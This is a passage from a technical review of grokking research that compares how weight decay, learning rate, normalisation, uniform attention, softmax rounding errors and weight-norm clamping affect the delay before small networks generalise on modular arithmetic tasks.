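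If the formula is correct, the delay should also follow the norm ratio when λ is constant. Truong and colleagues checked this with seven primes between 53 and 127, seven seeds each, at λ = 1. Measured and predicted delays correlated at 0.91 across the 49 runs. (The text describes the predictions as using the fitted rate, but the listed values match the formula with 2ηλ.)

Despite the correlation, the measured delay falls much more than the predicted delay. From the smallest prime to the largest, the predicted delay falls by 40%, from 1,679 steps to 1,004, while the measured delay falls by 72%, from 2,086 to 585. Larger primes also come with more training data, about 8,100 pairs instead of 1,400, which could shorten the delay in ways the norm ratio doesn't capture.

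The formula fits multiplication worse than addition. On multiplication modulo 97, with the same network and settings, the average delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm ratio. But the formula gives about 1,600 steps for multiplication and 1,300 for addition, so the norm ratio accounts for only a small part of the difference. The formula fits best when only λ varies within a single task, but any other process whose duration is proportional to 1/λ would fit those results equally well.

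### Comparing exponents

According to the contraction formula, the onset time is proportional to λ⁻¹ if the norm ratio is constant. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the onset time by a factor of about six, which gives an exponent of about −0.8 if the relationship is a power law.

Much of this gap arises because the formula describes the delay, while the onset time also includes the steps needed to fit the training data. The rescaled delays imply an actual delay of about 12,100 steps at λ = 0.1 and 990 steps at λ = 1, which gives an exponent of about −1.1. At λ = 1, fitting the training data takes roughly half of the time before the onset, and stronger decay does not shorten this time. The same runs therefore support an exponent of −0.8 if time is measured from the start of training, or −1.1 if it is measured from when the network has fit the training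 data.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, estimated several exponents at once in an experiment covering 384 combinations of task, network width, training fraction (the share of all pairs used for training), learning rate and weight decay, with one seed for most of them. The networks were MLPs with two hidden layers, trained for up to 150,000 steps on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 grokked. Kataria modelled their onset times as a product of powers of weight decay, learning rate, training fraction and network width. Width mattered least, with an exponent of −0.27. The table compares the other three exponents with those from the formula and from the runs by Truong and colleagues.

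| Quantity increased | Contraction formula | Truong and colleagues | Kataria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | −1 | −0.8 (onset), −1.1 (delay) | −0.64 |
| Learning rate | −1 | −1.6 (onset) | −0.50 (onset) |
| Training fraction | only through the norm ratio | not varied | −2.04 (onset) |

Kataria's exponent for weight decay has a standard error of 0.05, so chance does not explain its distance from −1. Two reasons for the gap are that Kataria again fitted onset times instead of delays, and that the fit leaves out the 59 censored runs, which were concentrated at weak decay. At λ = 0.1, fewer than 60% of the configurations grokked, compared with nearly all at λ = 1 and above. Leaving out the slowest runs makes grokking at weak decay look faster than it is, which flattens the slope. Kataria also fitted a survival model to all 356 runs, but reports only that its coefficients had the same signs.

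A single exponent may not describe these data well. When Kataria allowed the variables to interact, weight decay had less effect on networks with more training data. With natural logarithms, the fitted interaction makes the exponent on λ about 0.45 closer to zero at a training fraction of 97% than at 30%. The exponent of −0.64 is then an average over the values Kataria tested.

The exponent for data is a bigger problem for the contraction formula than the exponent for weight decay. Doubling the training fraction cuts the time to onset to about a quarter, while the same effect would require raising λ about ninefold. In the formula, data can affect the onset only by changing the norm ratio. Kumar and colleagues' account gives the amount of data a direct role, since it predicts that the delay disappears when there is enough data. This favours their account slightly, but more data would probably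 also help a generalising circuit outcompete a memorising one.

The upper limit on the weight decay at which networks grok depends on the setup. Almost all of Kataria's networks grokked at λ = 3, whereas most of the transformers in the other sweep did not grok at λ = 2. All ten transformers grokked at λ = 0.1, as did many of Kataria's networks, which is evidence against Kataria's conjecture that below about λ = 1 the memorised solution is stable and further training would not help.

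### The learning rate

The learning rate η should have the same effect as weight decay λ, because the contraction formula contains them only as the product ηλ. Truong and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, and the mean onset rose from 840 steps to 100,350, a factor of about 120. The real increase is larger, because one of the five runs at the lowest learning rate never grokked and the mean excludes it.

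Truong and colleagues report that a straight line in 1/η explains 92% of the variation in onset time. That figure depends mostly on the very slow runs, and the line predicts negative onset times for the two highest learning rates. They suggest that the learning rate also changes the norm at which the network memorises. Alternatively, a low learning rate may slow both the decay and whatever learning still has to happen during the plateau.

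Kataria's exponent of −0.50 comes from learning rates between 0.001 and 0.03, which barely overlap with this range. The onset may therefore depend steeply on the learning rate when it is low and only weakly when it is high. The architectures and batch sizes also differ, so the two exponents do not directly contradict each other. But they do show that one cannot treat ηλ as a single control for all networks. If onset time were inversely proportional to ηλ, the product of the two would be constant, but when Truong and colleagues varied η and λ on a grid, the product's spread was about 2.7 times its mean. Some of this spread probably comes from the runs at λ = 2, many of which barely learn.

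### The clock in a linear model

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a similar timescale for a model that is linear in its weights, without assuming that the total norm matters. If such a model has more weights than training examples, some changes to the weights alter predictions on new data without altering any training prediction. The training loss has no gradient in these directions, so the weights' random initial values there persist and make held-out predictions worse until weight decay removes them.

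How fast this happens depends on momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. With momentum β, each update is a running total of past gradients in which older ones count for less, by a factor of β per step. There are two ways to add weight decay:

- Coupled decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. The pull towards zero then passes through the running total and builds up to 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β), times its size.
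- Decoupled decay shrinks the weights directly, so momentum does not amplify it.

If the component that spoils the predictions has size *s* at the start and stops mattering at size ε, the delays for weak decay are

$$\text{coupled: } \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{decoupled: } \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

(There is no factor of two because *s* is a norm, not a squared norm.) With β = 0.9, coupled decay should end the plateau in a tenth of the time that decoupled decay of the same strength takes.

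Kim confirmed these results in a small linear model. With β = 0.95, the component shrank by 0.208% per step under coupled decay and 0.010% under decoupled decay, close to the predicted 20-fold difference. Kim also multiplied the component by various constants partway through training, which left all training predictions unchanged and shifted the end of the delay by the predicted amount. Because the theory is exact for this model, these runs test only the algebra and the code, not whether neural networks behave the same way.

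Kim trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 17 with coupled decay and 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% held-out accuracy, the onset was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01. All the runs used one seed. Kim did not test whether switching these networks to decoupled decay lengthens the delay by a factor of 1/(1 − β). That experiment would be valuable because the switch changes how fast the weights decay without changing η or λ. The sweeps by Truong and colleagues and by Kataria don't answer this question, since both used AdamW, which has decoupled decay and adapts its step sizes in a way that Kim's theory does not cover.

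One measurement inside the network did not fit the theory. At step 2,000, after the network had fit the training data but before it grokked, Kim identified the directions that affected held-out predictions but not training predictions. The component along these directions should have shrunk at the same rate as the held-out loss, but it shrank several times more slowly. Kim attributes this to the network still learning features, which changed the relevant directions. The timing therefore matched the prediction even though the mechanism behind it did not hold in its simple form.

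### Changing weight decay during the plateau

A sweep that sets λ from the first step changes both the plateau and what the network memorises. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, the squared norm at the time of fitting was 13,419 with λ = 0.1 and 2,648 with λ = 1. Changing λ partway through a run avoids this problem.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, did so on multiplication modulo 97, starting from λ = 1, with three seeds. The change came when the network's internal vectors for different answers had begun to separate, which happened at step 4,667 on average. Raising λ to 3 brought the mean onset forward from step 5,567 to step 5,000. This gain of about 10% looks small for a tripling of weight decay, but by then there was little of the plateau left to save. Counting from the moment of the change gives a different picture:

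| λ after the change | Mean steps to onset | Expected if proportional to 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 900 | – |
| 3 | 333 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 11,600 | 9,000 |

Three seeds are too few to establish an exponent, but these times are close to what one would expect if the remaining length of the plateau is proportional to 1/λ. According to a caption in the paper, Golwala reversed each change after 500 steps. If so, the weak decay should have delayed grokking by at most about 500 steps, not more than 10,000. The results make more sense if λ stayed at 0.1.

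The clock again fits better than the idea that weights shrink freely. In eight other runs on the same task, the network grokked at step 5,100 on average, and the weight norm at that point was still above 75% of its step-3,000 value in every run. Weight decay alone would have removed almost 90% of the norm in that time. In the 14 runs with a clear delay that Kataria examined, the norm did fall a long way, to a median of 42% of its value at fitting. The two results are compatible if most of the fall comes early, but then something other than the need for a smaller norm must be delaying grokking in the last part of the plateau.

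### Why the right clock does not identify the mechanism

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, arrive at the same timescale from the opposite direction. In their theory, weight decay helps because it prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. It keeps the outputs slightly smaller than the targets, and the remaining error is largest for patterns that the current features represent poorly. For a two-layer network, the share of a pattern that stays unfitted is

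$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

where Λ measures how strongly the network's features respond to that pattern, and λ is in suitably normalised units. If Λ is 98 times λ, the network misses 2% of the pattern, and if Λ is twice λ, it misses half. This leftover error makes the weak features grow, and once they are strong enough the held-out answers become correct. The growth takes a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

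They tested this on addition modulo 23 with a grid of 7,560 MLPs and another of 1,890 transformers. In both grids, the onset followed 1/(ηλ) among the runs that grokked. The theory also explains why too much decay is harmful. Beyond a certain λ, the features cannot grow strong enough to generalise, and at some higher λ the network cannot fit even the training data.

So a theory in which features must change and Kim's theory, in which they are fixed, lead to the same scaling law. Pracher and colleagues note this, and add that others have proved similar scaling for ridge regression, a linear method that learns no features.

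This agreement arises because, once a network has fitted its training data, the gradients that drove the fitting have mostly faded, and ηλ is often the only slow rate left. Any process that weight decay drives will then take a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), whether weights are shrinking, circuits are competing or features are growing. A smooth response to λ is therefore good evidence that weight decay controls the length of the delay in these experiments, but almost no evidence about which of these processes must happen before the network generalizes.

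Changing something other than λ could separate the accounts. If the generalising solution could be made more efficient, it would need a smaller norm. Truong and colleagues note that this lowers $V_{\text{post}}$ and should lengthen the delay, because the weights have further to shrink. If two circuits compete, the delay should instead get shorter, because a larger advantage should let the generalising circuit take over sooner. Another option is to control the norm directly, as some experiments do by clamping it.

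### Grokking without weight decay or without a falling norm

Neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm is necessary for grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) cites work by Thilak and colleagues in which sudden improvements in generalisation came with unstable training and rapid increases in the weight norm, a pattern they called the slingshot mechanism. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes this mechanism as one in which the final layer's weights grow and then level off in models trained without regularisation.

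Gning and Dohmatob's solvable model shows how a delay can arise when λ = 0. One input feature determines the label but is very weak, and hundreds of others are pure noise. The model quickly fits most of the training labels using the noise. The coefficient on the real feature is a product of two weights, so it grows slowly while both are small, over a time inversely proportional to the strength of the signal. As the coefficient grows, the real feature accounts for more of the labels, and the gradients themselves remove the weights on the noise.

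Their equations also imply that the total norm can rise during the delay. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a signal strength of 0.1, the squared norm rises from roughly 9, nearly all of it in the memorising weights, to 20, all of it in the weights on the real feature. The norm account could reasonably be revised to refer only to the norm of the memorising weights, which does fall, but the revised account is less simple because it requires knowing which weights do the memorising.

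In this model, stronger weight decay also has the unusual effect of lengthening the delay, to a first approximation, because it slows the growth of the weights on the real feature. If stronger decay delays generalisation in a network that has already fitted its data, the delay is probably the time useful weights take to grow rather than the time memorising weights take to shrink.

Truong and colleagues reply to such cases by limiting their theory to training with weight decay and treating the others as separate mechanisms. This is consistent, but it means a shrinking norm can explain at most how long one kind of grokking takes. They also cite as support their results on sparse parity, where the label depends on three bits of a longer string. Their networks' squared norm rose by 64–97% after fitting, and there was no delay, as the theory predicts. This is weak support, because when a network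 generalises immediately there is no delay for any theory to explain.

Linear models raise a similar difficulty for the other two accounts. According to work that Pracher and colleagues cite, linear estimators, Gaussian processes and ridge regression can all grok, although none of them learns features or builds competing circuits in the usual sense. Grokking therefore does not always require feature learning.

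Feature change could still cause the delay in neural networks, which do change their features during the plateau. Pracher and colleagues trained an MLP on addition modulo 97 and saw periodic patterns in its features sharpen between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. But this evidence is again only correlational. A stronger test would be to freeze the features once the network has fitted its training data, leave weight decay on, and check whether held-out accuracy still rises.

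## Architectures that remove the grokking delay

Another approach is to build a network in which memorising is harder from the start, whereas weight decay acts on a network that has already memorised its training data. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, made two changes to a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, and each removed the grokking delay. One change keeps every vector at the same norm, so the network cannot store information in a vector's size. The other forces the network to attend equally to every token.

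### Keeping every vector at the same norm

Nothing limits how large the vector at a position can become as successive layers add to it. Most transformers use LayerNorm to control the scale of what a layer reads. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)} + b$$

Training can adjust *g* and *b*, so the network can still rescale the result, and the vector passed from layer to layer can still grow. A simpler variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean.

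Yildirim replaced LayerNorm with a strict projection, *x*/‖*x*‖, before the attention layer and the MLP and again after each has added its output. Every vector then has norm 1, so only its direction can carry information. The output scores, or logits, are bounded too. The logit for answer *c* is

$$z_c = 10\cos\theta_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the final vector and the output weights for *c*. Each network trained on 30% of the pairs, with ten seeds per setup. The table gives the mean epoch at which the networks generalised:

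| Architecture | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, λ = 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm, λ = 1 | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Sphere, λ = 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Sphere, λ = 0 | 2,480 | 820 |
| Sphere, λ = 0, Fourier start | 2,100 | 711 |

At the lower learning rate, the sphere without weight decay generalised 22 times sooner than the LayerNorm baseline. The slowest sphere run took 3,200 epochs and the fastest baseline run took 32,800, so chance cannot explain the gap. In the sphere, held-out accuracy rose together with training accuracy, and much earlier than in the baseline. Slower memorisation alone could remove the plateau, but it would not explain the earlier rise in held-out accuracy.

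The size of the speed-up depends on the learning rate. At 0.0006 it was 9.5-fold, less than half as large. Raising the learning rate sixfold made the baseline itself generalise about seven times sooner. Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each architecture in their attention experiments, but Yildirim did not, so the gap between well-tuned versions could be smaller still.

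The same learning rate can also have different effects in the two architectures. In the sphere, doubling the output weights for an answer leaves its logit unchanged, but an update of a given size then turns those weights through only about half the angle. At the higher learning rate, the sphere's standard deviation across seeds was 853 epochs with weight decay and 199 without. Yildirim attributes this to weight decay continually shrinking the weights, so that each update turns them further. Insensitivity to weight scale also complicates experiments that clamp the weight norm of networks with LayerNorm.

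Since the spherical model generalised just as early with λ = 0, it did not need weight decay to remove a memorised solution. Yildirim interprets this using the delay law of Truong and colleagues. If the sphere prevents high-norm memorisation, the norm ratio is close to one and the delay should vanish. The result is compatible with this norm account but does not test it, because the projection limits the norm of the vectors, not of the weights, and Yildirim infers the smaller ratio from the architecture instead of measuring it. The formula also gives zero divided by zero when λ = 0 and the norm ratio is one.

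The addition baselines also had unbounded logits, unlike the sphere, so bounding the logits could have caused some of the speed-up. Yildirim reports that a LayerNorm network with bounded logits still had a long plateau, and the experiments on multiplication modulo 113 support this. Every network in those experiments had bounded logits, yet the LayerNorm baseline took 28,220 epochs on average to reach 95% held-out accuracy, while the sphere without weight decay took 2,200, a 13-fold difference. Bounding the logits therefore cannot account for most of the speed-up, at least on multiplication.

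### Checking that the solution is the same

Yildirim then looked for the Fourier solution inside the trained networks by finding the five strongest frequencies in the weights from the MLP to the output and deleting everything else from the logits. Held-out accuracy stayed at 99.98% with LayerNorm and 99.96% with the sphere. On multiplication, which for non-zero numbers also reduces to adding positions on a circle, accuracy with the sphere stayed above 99.75%.

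The internal structure varied more than one would guess from these figures. For each main frequency, Yildirim measured how well the sine and cosine of the sum explained the variation in MLP activations. The best frequency explained about 54% of it with LayerNorm and about 63% in the spherical network without weight decay. In the spherical network with weight decay, no frequency explained more than about 29%, but that network also generalised far earlier than the baseline, so an untidy Fourier circuit can evidently form early too.

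The five-frequency test does not rule out the "pizza", one of the other algorithms that Zhong and colleagues found. The pizza averages two points on the circle and works from the midpoint. Like the usual angle-adding solution (the "clock"), it uses a few frequencies, so both would pass the test.

Yildirim also initialised some of the spheres with the sines and cosines for five frequencies in ten entries of each number's embedding. Without weight decay, this brought generalisation forward by only 13–15%. Finding suitable frequencies therefore seems to take up little of the sphere's training time, unless the network made little use of the ones it was given. Initialising the LayerNorm baseline the same way would be more informative, because it would show whether finding those frequencies takes up most of its long plateau.

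### A task where order matters

To test whether the sphere speeds up learning in general, Yildirim used a negative control, the composition of permutations in S5, which is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the result of doing one after the other. The result depends on the order. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third turns ABC into BCA, but doing the swaps in the other order gives CAB. Adding angles on a circle gives the same result in either order, so the clock algorithm cannot solve this task.

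If the sphere helps because it suits circular Fourier features, it should not help on S5. If it simply makes training more efficient, it should help there too. The networks trained on 30% of the 14,400 pairs for up to 100,000 epochs:

| Architecture | Runs that generalised | Mean epoch, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 8 of 10 | 39,900 |
| RMSNorm | 8 of 10 | 38,250 |
| Sphere, λ = 1 | 0 of 10 | – |
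| Sphere, λ = 0 | 0 of 10 | – |

The difference between eight successes and none is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0007 by Fisher's exact test). It rules out a speed-up that works on every task, but is weaker evidence that the sphere helps on addition because of the circle. An ideal negative control shows no effect, whereas the sphere did harm on S5. Its networks fitted the training data perfectly but never generalised. The sphere could speed up learning on many tasks but happen to impair the solutions that S5 requires.

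It is also unclear why a sphere should suit addition and not S5. Yildirim cites one account in which trained networks represent each permutation as a matrix that rotates or reflects a space of several dimensions. All such matrices of a given dimension have the same norm, so they would also fit on a sphere. In another account, the networks sort permutations into subgroups and their cosets, and the effect of a sphere on that solution is harder to predict. Yildirim does not claim that the sphere is fundamentally incompatible with S5.

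The learning rate differed as well. No network generalised on S5 within 100,000 epochs at the rates used for addition, so Yildirim raised the rate to 0.001. The spherical network with weight decay was already erratic on addition at 0.0006. A rate between 0.0006 and 0.001, or a longer run, might have worked better for that network.

Evidence from language modelling also makes a broader speed-up plausible. Loshchilov and colleagues reported that nGPT, a transformer that keeps its vectors on a sphere, trains 4 to 20 times faster than an ordinary one, although language has no obvious circular structure. Yildirim replies that nGPT adds trainable scaling factors, which let the network bypass the constraint where it does not suit the task. One could test this by adding such factors to the spherical network trained on S5. If that network then generalised sooner than the baselines, the spherical constraint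 would be useful beyond circular tasks.

### Fixing attention at one third

Yildirim's other intervention sets every attention score to zero, so the softmax gives *a*, *b* and the equals sign one third of the attention each. The network can still solve the task, because addition needs only the sum of the two numbers' vectors. Yildirim hypothesised that adaptive attention makes particular pairs easier to memorise. With uniform attention, all ten LayerNorm networks reached 100% held-out accuracy within 20,000 epochs. All ten spherical networks without weight decay did too, but only six of the ten with weight decay did.

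Reaching perfect accuracy within 20,000 epochs does not by itself show a speed-up, because ordinary LayerNorm networks took at most 9,400 epochs at the higher learning rate. The evidence that the plateau disappeared comes from the training curves, which the paper shows for one seed. The comparison also changed AdamW's β₂, which controls how long the size of past gradients influences the optimiser's updates. It was 0.98 instead of 0.999, and this could have affected the timing too.

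A more interesting confound is that uniform attention can make the network treat (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) as the same input. Each training pair then teaches the network the answer to its mirror image as well. With 30% of pairs in the training set, the chance that a pair or its mirror image is there is

$$1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51,$$

so the effective training share rises to about 51%. In Kataria's experiments, onset time varied with the training share to the power −2.04. If the same exponent applied here, the extra data alone would make grokking faster by a factor of

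$$\left(\frac{0.51}{0.30}\right)^{2.04} \approx 3.0.$$

The exponent for addition alone was −1.95, which gives 2.8. This calculation is only illustrative, because Kataria's networks were MLPs that took the two embeddings side by side as input, and Kataria notes that nobody has measured the exponent for attention models.

The symmetry may also be incomplete. Transformers usually add a position vector to each token's embedding so the network can tell which token came first. Uniform attention on its own would remove this information, because the position vectors have the same sum whichever number comes first. But if LayerNorm or the sphere rescales each vector before the head averages them, the amount of rescaling depends on the combination of token and position, so some information about order remains.

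Yildirim's S5 results suggest that networks with uniform attention can still tell the two input orders apart. On S5, the LayerNorm networks with uniform attention reached a peak of 99% accuracy, averaged over five seeds. Only about 6% of pairs in S5 give the same result in both orders, so a network that ignored order could get at most about two thirds of the held-out pairs right. The addition networks had the same core architecture, so they could probably tell the orders apart too. The 51% figure is therefore an upper limit. The addition networks may still treat both orders almost identically early in training, before they learn to use the small differences that position makes.

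*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested the effect of mirrored data directly by adding the swapped copy of each training pair. For modular addition with 5,000 examples, the mean onset of grokking fell from 27,167 to 10,171 steps, a factor of 2.7, which is close to the calculated factor. However, the results were very noisy, and in one comparison with 4,000 examples the swapped copies slowed grokking.

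The S5 results also fit the symmetry explanation better than the memorisation hypothesis. S5 lacks this symmetry, and uniform attention did not noticeably speed up the LayerNorm networks there. If adaptive attention mainly made memorising easier, removing it should have helped on S5 too. Two further controls could distinguish between the explanations on addition. One is to keep adaptive attention and add the mirrored pairs to the training set. The other is to fix attention at unequal shares, such as 50%, 20% and 30%, which prevents the network from adapting its attention but keeps the two numbers distinct.

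### Moving LayerNorm around

Yildirim's baselines already contain LayerNorm, so they do not show what normalisation does by itself. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) started from a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm and inserted it at different points. They used the task and training settings of Nanda and colleagues and trained for 10,000 epochs.

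| What LayerNorm rescales | Effect on grokking |
|---|---|
| Input to the MLP | Fastest |
| Inputs to the MLP and to attention | Faster than no LayerNorm, slower than MLP input alone |
| Input to the values only | Much faster than no LayerNorm, slower than MLP input alone |
| Inputs to queries, keys and values | Slightly faster than no LayerNorm |
| Inputs to queries and keys only | No generalisation within 10,000 epochs |

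This design is useful because the number of layers, the data and the optimiser stay the same, and the effect depends on the exact location. The hypothesis that more normalisation speeds up training would not predict this pattern.

Singh and colleagues propose that the MLP memorises by using the size of its input as a shortcut. To test this, they trained a network without LayerNorm and, at each step, also computed the loss with the MLP's input divided by its norm, without training on that second loss. The second loss was far higher than the ordinary training loss while the network was memorising, and it fell when the network grokked. The memorised solution therefore depended heavily on the size of the input, more than the generalising solution did. LayerNorm on the values limits how much attention contributes to that size, which would explain why it also helps.

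The main comparison gave much the same pattern when repeated with RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, so the effect probably doesn't depend on mean subtraction. Networks that generalised earlier also developed periodic structure in their embeddings earlier, which suggests that normalising the MLP's input made them learn the usual Fourier solution sooner.

The failure with queries and keys seems to conflict with Yildirim's result, since the spherical model also rescales those inputs and still generalises early. According to Singh and colleagues, LayerNorm on these inputs made attention too concentrated for addition, which requires information from both numbers. The sphere should instead spread attention more evenly, because it produces smaller scores. LayerNorm initially gives a vector with 128 entries a norm of about √128, while the sphere gives it a norm of 1. Scores are products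 of queries and keys, so the same weights give scores 128 times smaller in the sphere.

Attention in the spherical model should therefore be almost uniform, at least early in training. That would reconcile the two results, but it also means Yildirim's two interventions may overlap. Part of the spherical model's advantage on addition could come from near-uniform attention rather than from removing information about vector size. Setting the sphere's radius to 11.3 would test this, because vectors would still have a fixed norm but attention could sharpen as easily as with LayerNorm.

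The factor of 10 in the sphere's logits may matter too. Singh and colleagues multiplied the logits of an ordinary transformer by a constant and found that larger constants made it generalise sooner at a fixed learning rate. Kumar and colleagues argue that a larger output scale makes training lazier, which should delay generalisation. Singh and colleagues did see a delay when they divided the learning rate by the square of the constant, which is the right correction for plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss. With AdamW, however, this correction lowers both the effective learning rate and the weight decay, and either change could cause the delay.

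### Rounding errors in the loss

Bounding the logits also prevents a numerical failure that can stop grokking altogether. A network's confidence in the correct answer *t* depends on the margin

$$m = z_t - \ln \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j},$$

and the gradient on the correct logit is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1.$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. So once *m* exceeds about 16.6, the computed gradient is zero, although the true gradient is small and negative. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this softmax collapse.

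Prieto and colleagues argue that grokking tasks push networks towards softmax collapse. When a network gets every training answer right, multiplying all its logits by a constant above 1 lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Enlarging the weights has this effect, and after memorisation the updates to the output layer pointed largely along the weights themselves, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. They think it causes the grokking delay and leads to softmax collapse, which would explain why many networks never grok without weight decay.

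Changing numerical precision tests the second claim unusually cleanly, because it leaves the architecture, the data and the mathematical definition of the loss the same. Prieto and colleagues trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, held-out accuracy began to rise, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. Collapse came earliest with 16-bit arithmetic and latest with 64-bit. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, it came before held-out accuracy began to rise, even with 64-bit arithmetic. In another experiment, they set the gradient for the correct answer to zero at epoch 6,000 in a network that was generalising, and the network stopped improving.

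They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows and shrinks more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \geq 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0 \end{cases}$$

With this replacement, called StableMax, MLPs trained on 40% of the data grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose. However, StableMax also changes the loss function, so its effect might not come only from avoiding rounding errors.

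Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed that ambiguity by rewriting the gradient in an equivalent form,

$$-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}},$$

which stays accurate because it never subtracts 1. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the corrected loss led to earlier grokking on all five seeds and a final held-out accuracy of 100%, compared with 94% for the standard loss. StableMax reached 97%. The corrected loss did equally well when they computed it in 16-bit arithmetic.

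Rounding errors can also help a network generalise. They cause the loss spikes of the slingshot mechanism by making the gradient for the correct answer disappear. Adam adapts to tiny gradients, then takes oversized steps when the missing gradient returns. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, removed the spikes by computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. But on modular division without weight decay, each spike had come with a rise in held-out accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. On a different task, also without weight decay, Barron and colleagues found that a spike cut held-out accuracy from 61% to 23%, while accuracy with the corrected loss kept rising to 85%. They attribute the difference to LayerNorm before the output layer. With LayerNorm there, a spike enlarges the weights without enlarging the logits, which acts like a reduction in the learning rate.

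Softmax collapse cannot explain the whole grokking delay. Barron and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues computed their loss in 64-bit arithmetic, where collapse starts only at a margin of about 36.7. With weight decay and Adam's default settings, the margin levels off at around 18, too low for collapse. Yet Nanda and colleagues' networks took about 10,000 epochs to generalise.

Prieto and colleagues explain such delays by naïve loss minimisation, which does not depend on rounding. To test this, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the weights:

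$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{w\cdot\nabla L}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Here *w* is the vector of weights and *L* is the loss. A transformer trained with this orthogonal gradient step and no weight decay reached 100% held-out accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without an initial period of memorising. An MLP trained this way on addition generalised sooner than one trained with the best weight decay tested. This is strong evidence that growth in the direction of *w* prolongs the plateau. But the step also keeps the weights from growing quickly, so later updates remain larger relative to the weights, which could also speed up learning.

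With the orthogonal step, final accuracy rose from 60.0% to 62.7% on the image dataset CIFAR-100 but fell slightly on ImageNet and on a language-modelling task. The step is therefore unlikely to improve results on every task, though final accuracy does not measure whether learning was faster early on.

Rounding may also have slowed some of the baselines in Yildirim's experiments. With logits between −10 and 10 and 112 wrong answers, the sphere's margin can be at most 20 − ln 112, or about 15.3, which is below the 32-bit limit of 16.6. The LayerNorm baselines on addition had no such bound on their margin, and their held-out accuracy oscillated during the plateau, as one would expect from loss spikes. Part of the 22-fold speed-up on addition could therefore come from avoiding rounding errors. Retraining those baselines with the corrected loss would show how much.

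## Holding one internal quantity fixed during training

A clamp holds the proposed cause at a chosen value while training otherwise continues as usual. This is more direct than changing the architecture or λ, which usually changes other things too. If the clamped run and its control share their starting weights, their data and every training step before the clamp begins, any difference between them must come from the clamp. That difference could still be due to a side effect of the clamp rather than to the proposed cause being held fixed, and most of the doubts about these experiments concern side effects.

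### Clamping the weight norm

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports an experiment of this kind on two-layer MLPs learning addition modulo 59 from 40% of the pairs, with λ = 1. In an ordinary run, the weight norm rises while the network memorises and then falls. The networks grokked when the norm had fallen to about 54.6, and that value varied by only 1–2% when the researchers changed the amount of training data. This made 54.6 look like a threshold the norm has to reach.

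To test this, the researchers multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step, so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple ρ of 54.6. This leaves the proportions between the weights as they were. They ran 16 seeds per setting for up to 30,000 steps. The table gives the median number of steps before grokking:

| Held norm (usual norm = 1) | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
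|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so 54.6 is not a threshold. But the norm had a large effect on timing. At a learning rate of 0.001, networks held at the highest norm took 19 times as long to grok as those held at the lowest. A finer sweep showed that the time grew in proportion to $e^{7.64\rho}$ for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, so adding 10% of the usual norm roughly doubled it. In free training, weight decay keeps removing the excess norm, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the norm ratio. The delay grows faster under the clamp because the excess stays.

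### Delay or prevention

With the norm held at 1.30 times its usual value and a learning rate of 0.001, no network grokked before step 20,000. The researchers originally stopped training there and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. When they trained for 30,000 steps, between 12 and 16 of the 16 networks grokked at each learning rate. When they trained for 160,000 steps, all the networks grokked, the slowest before step 47,000.

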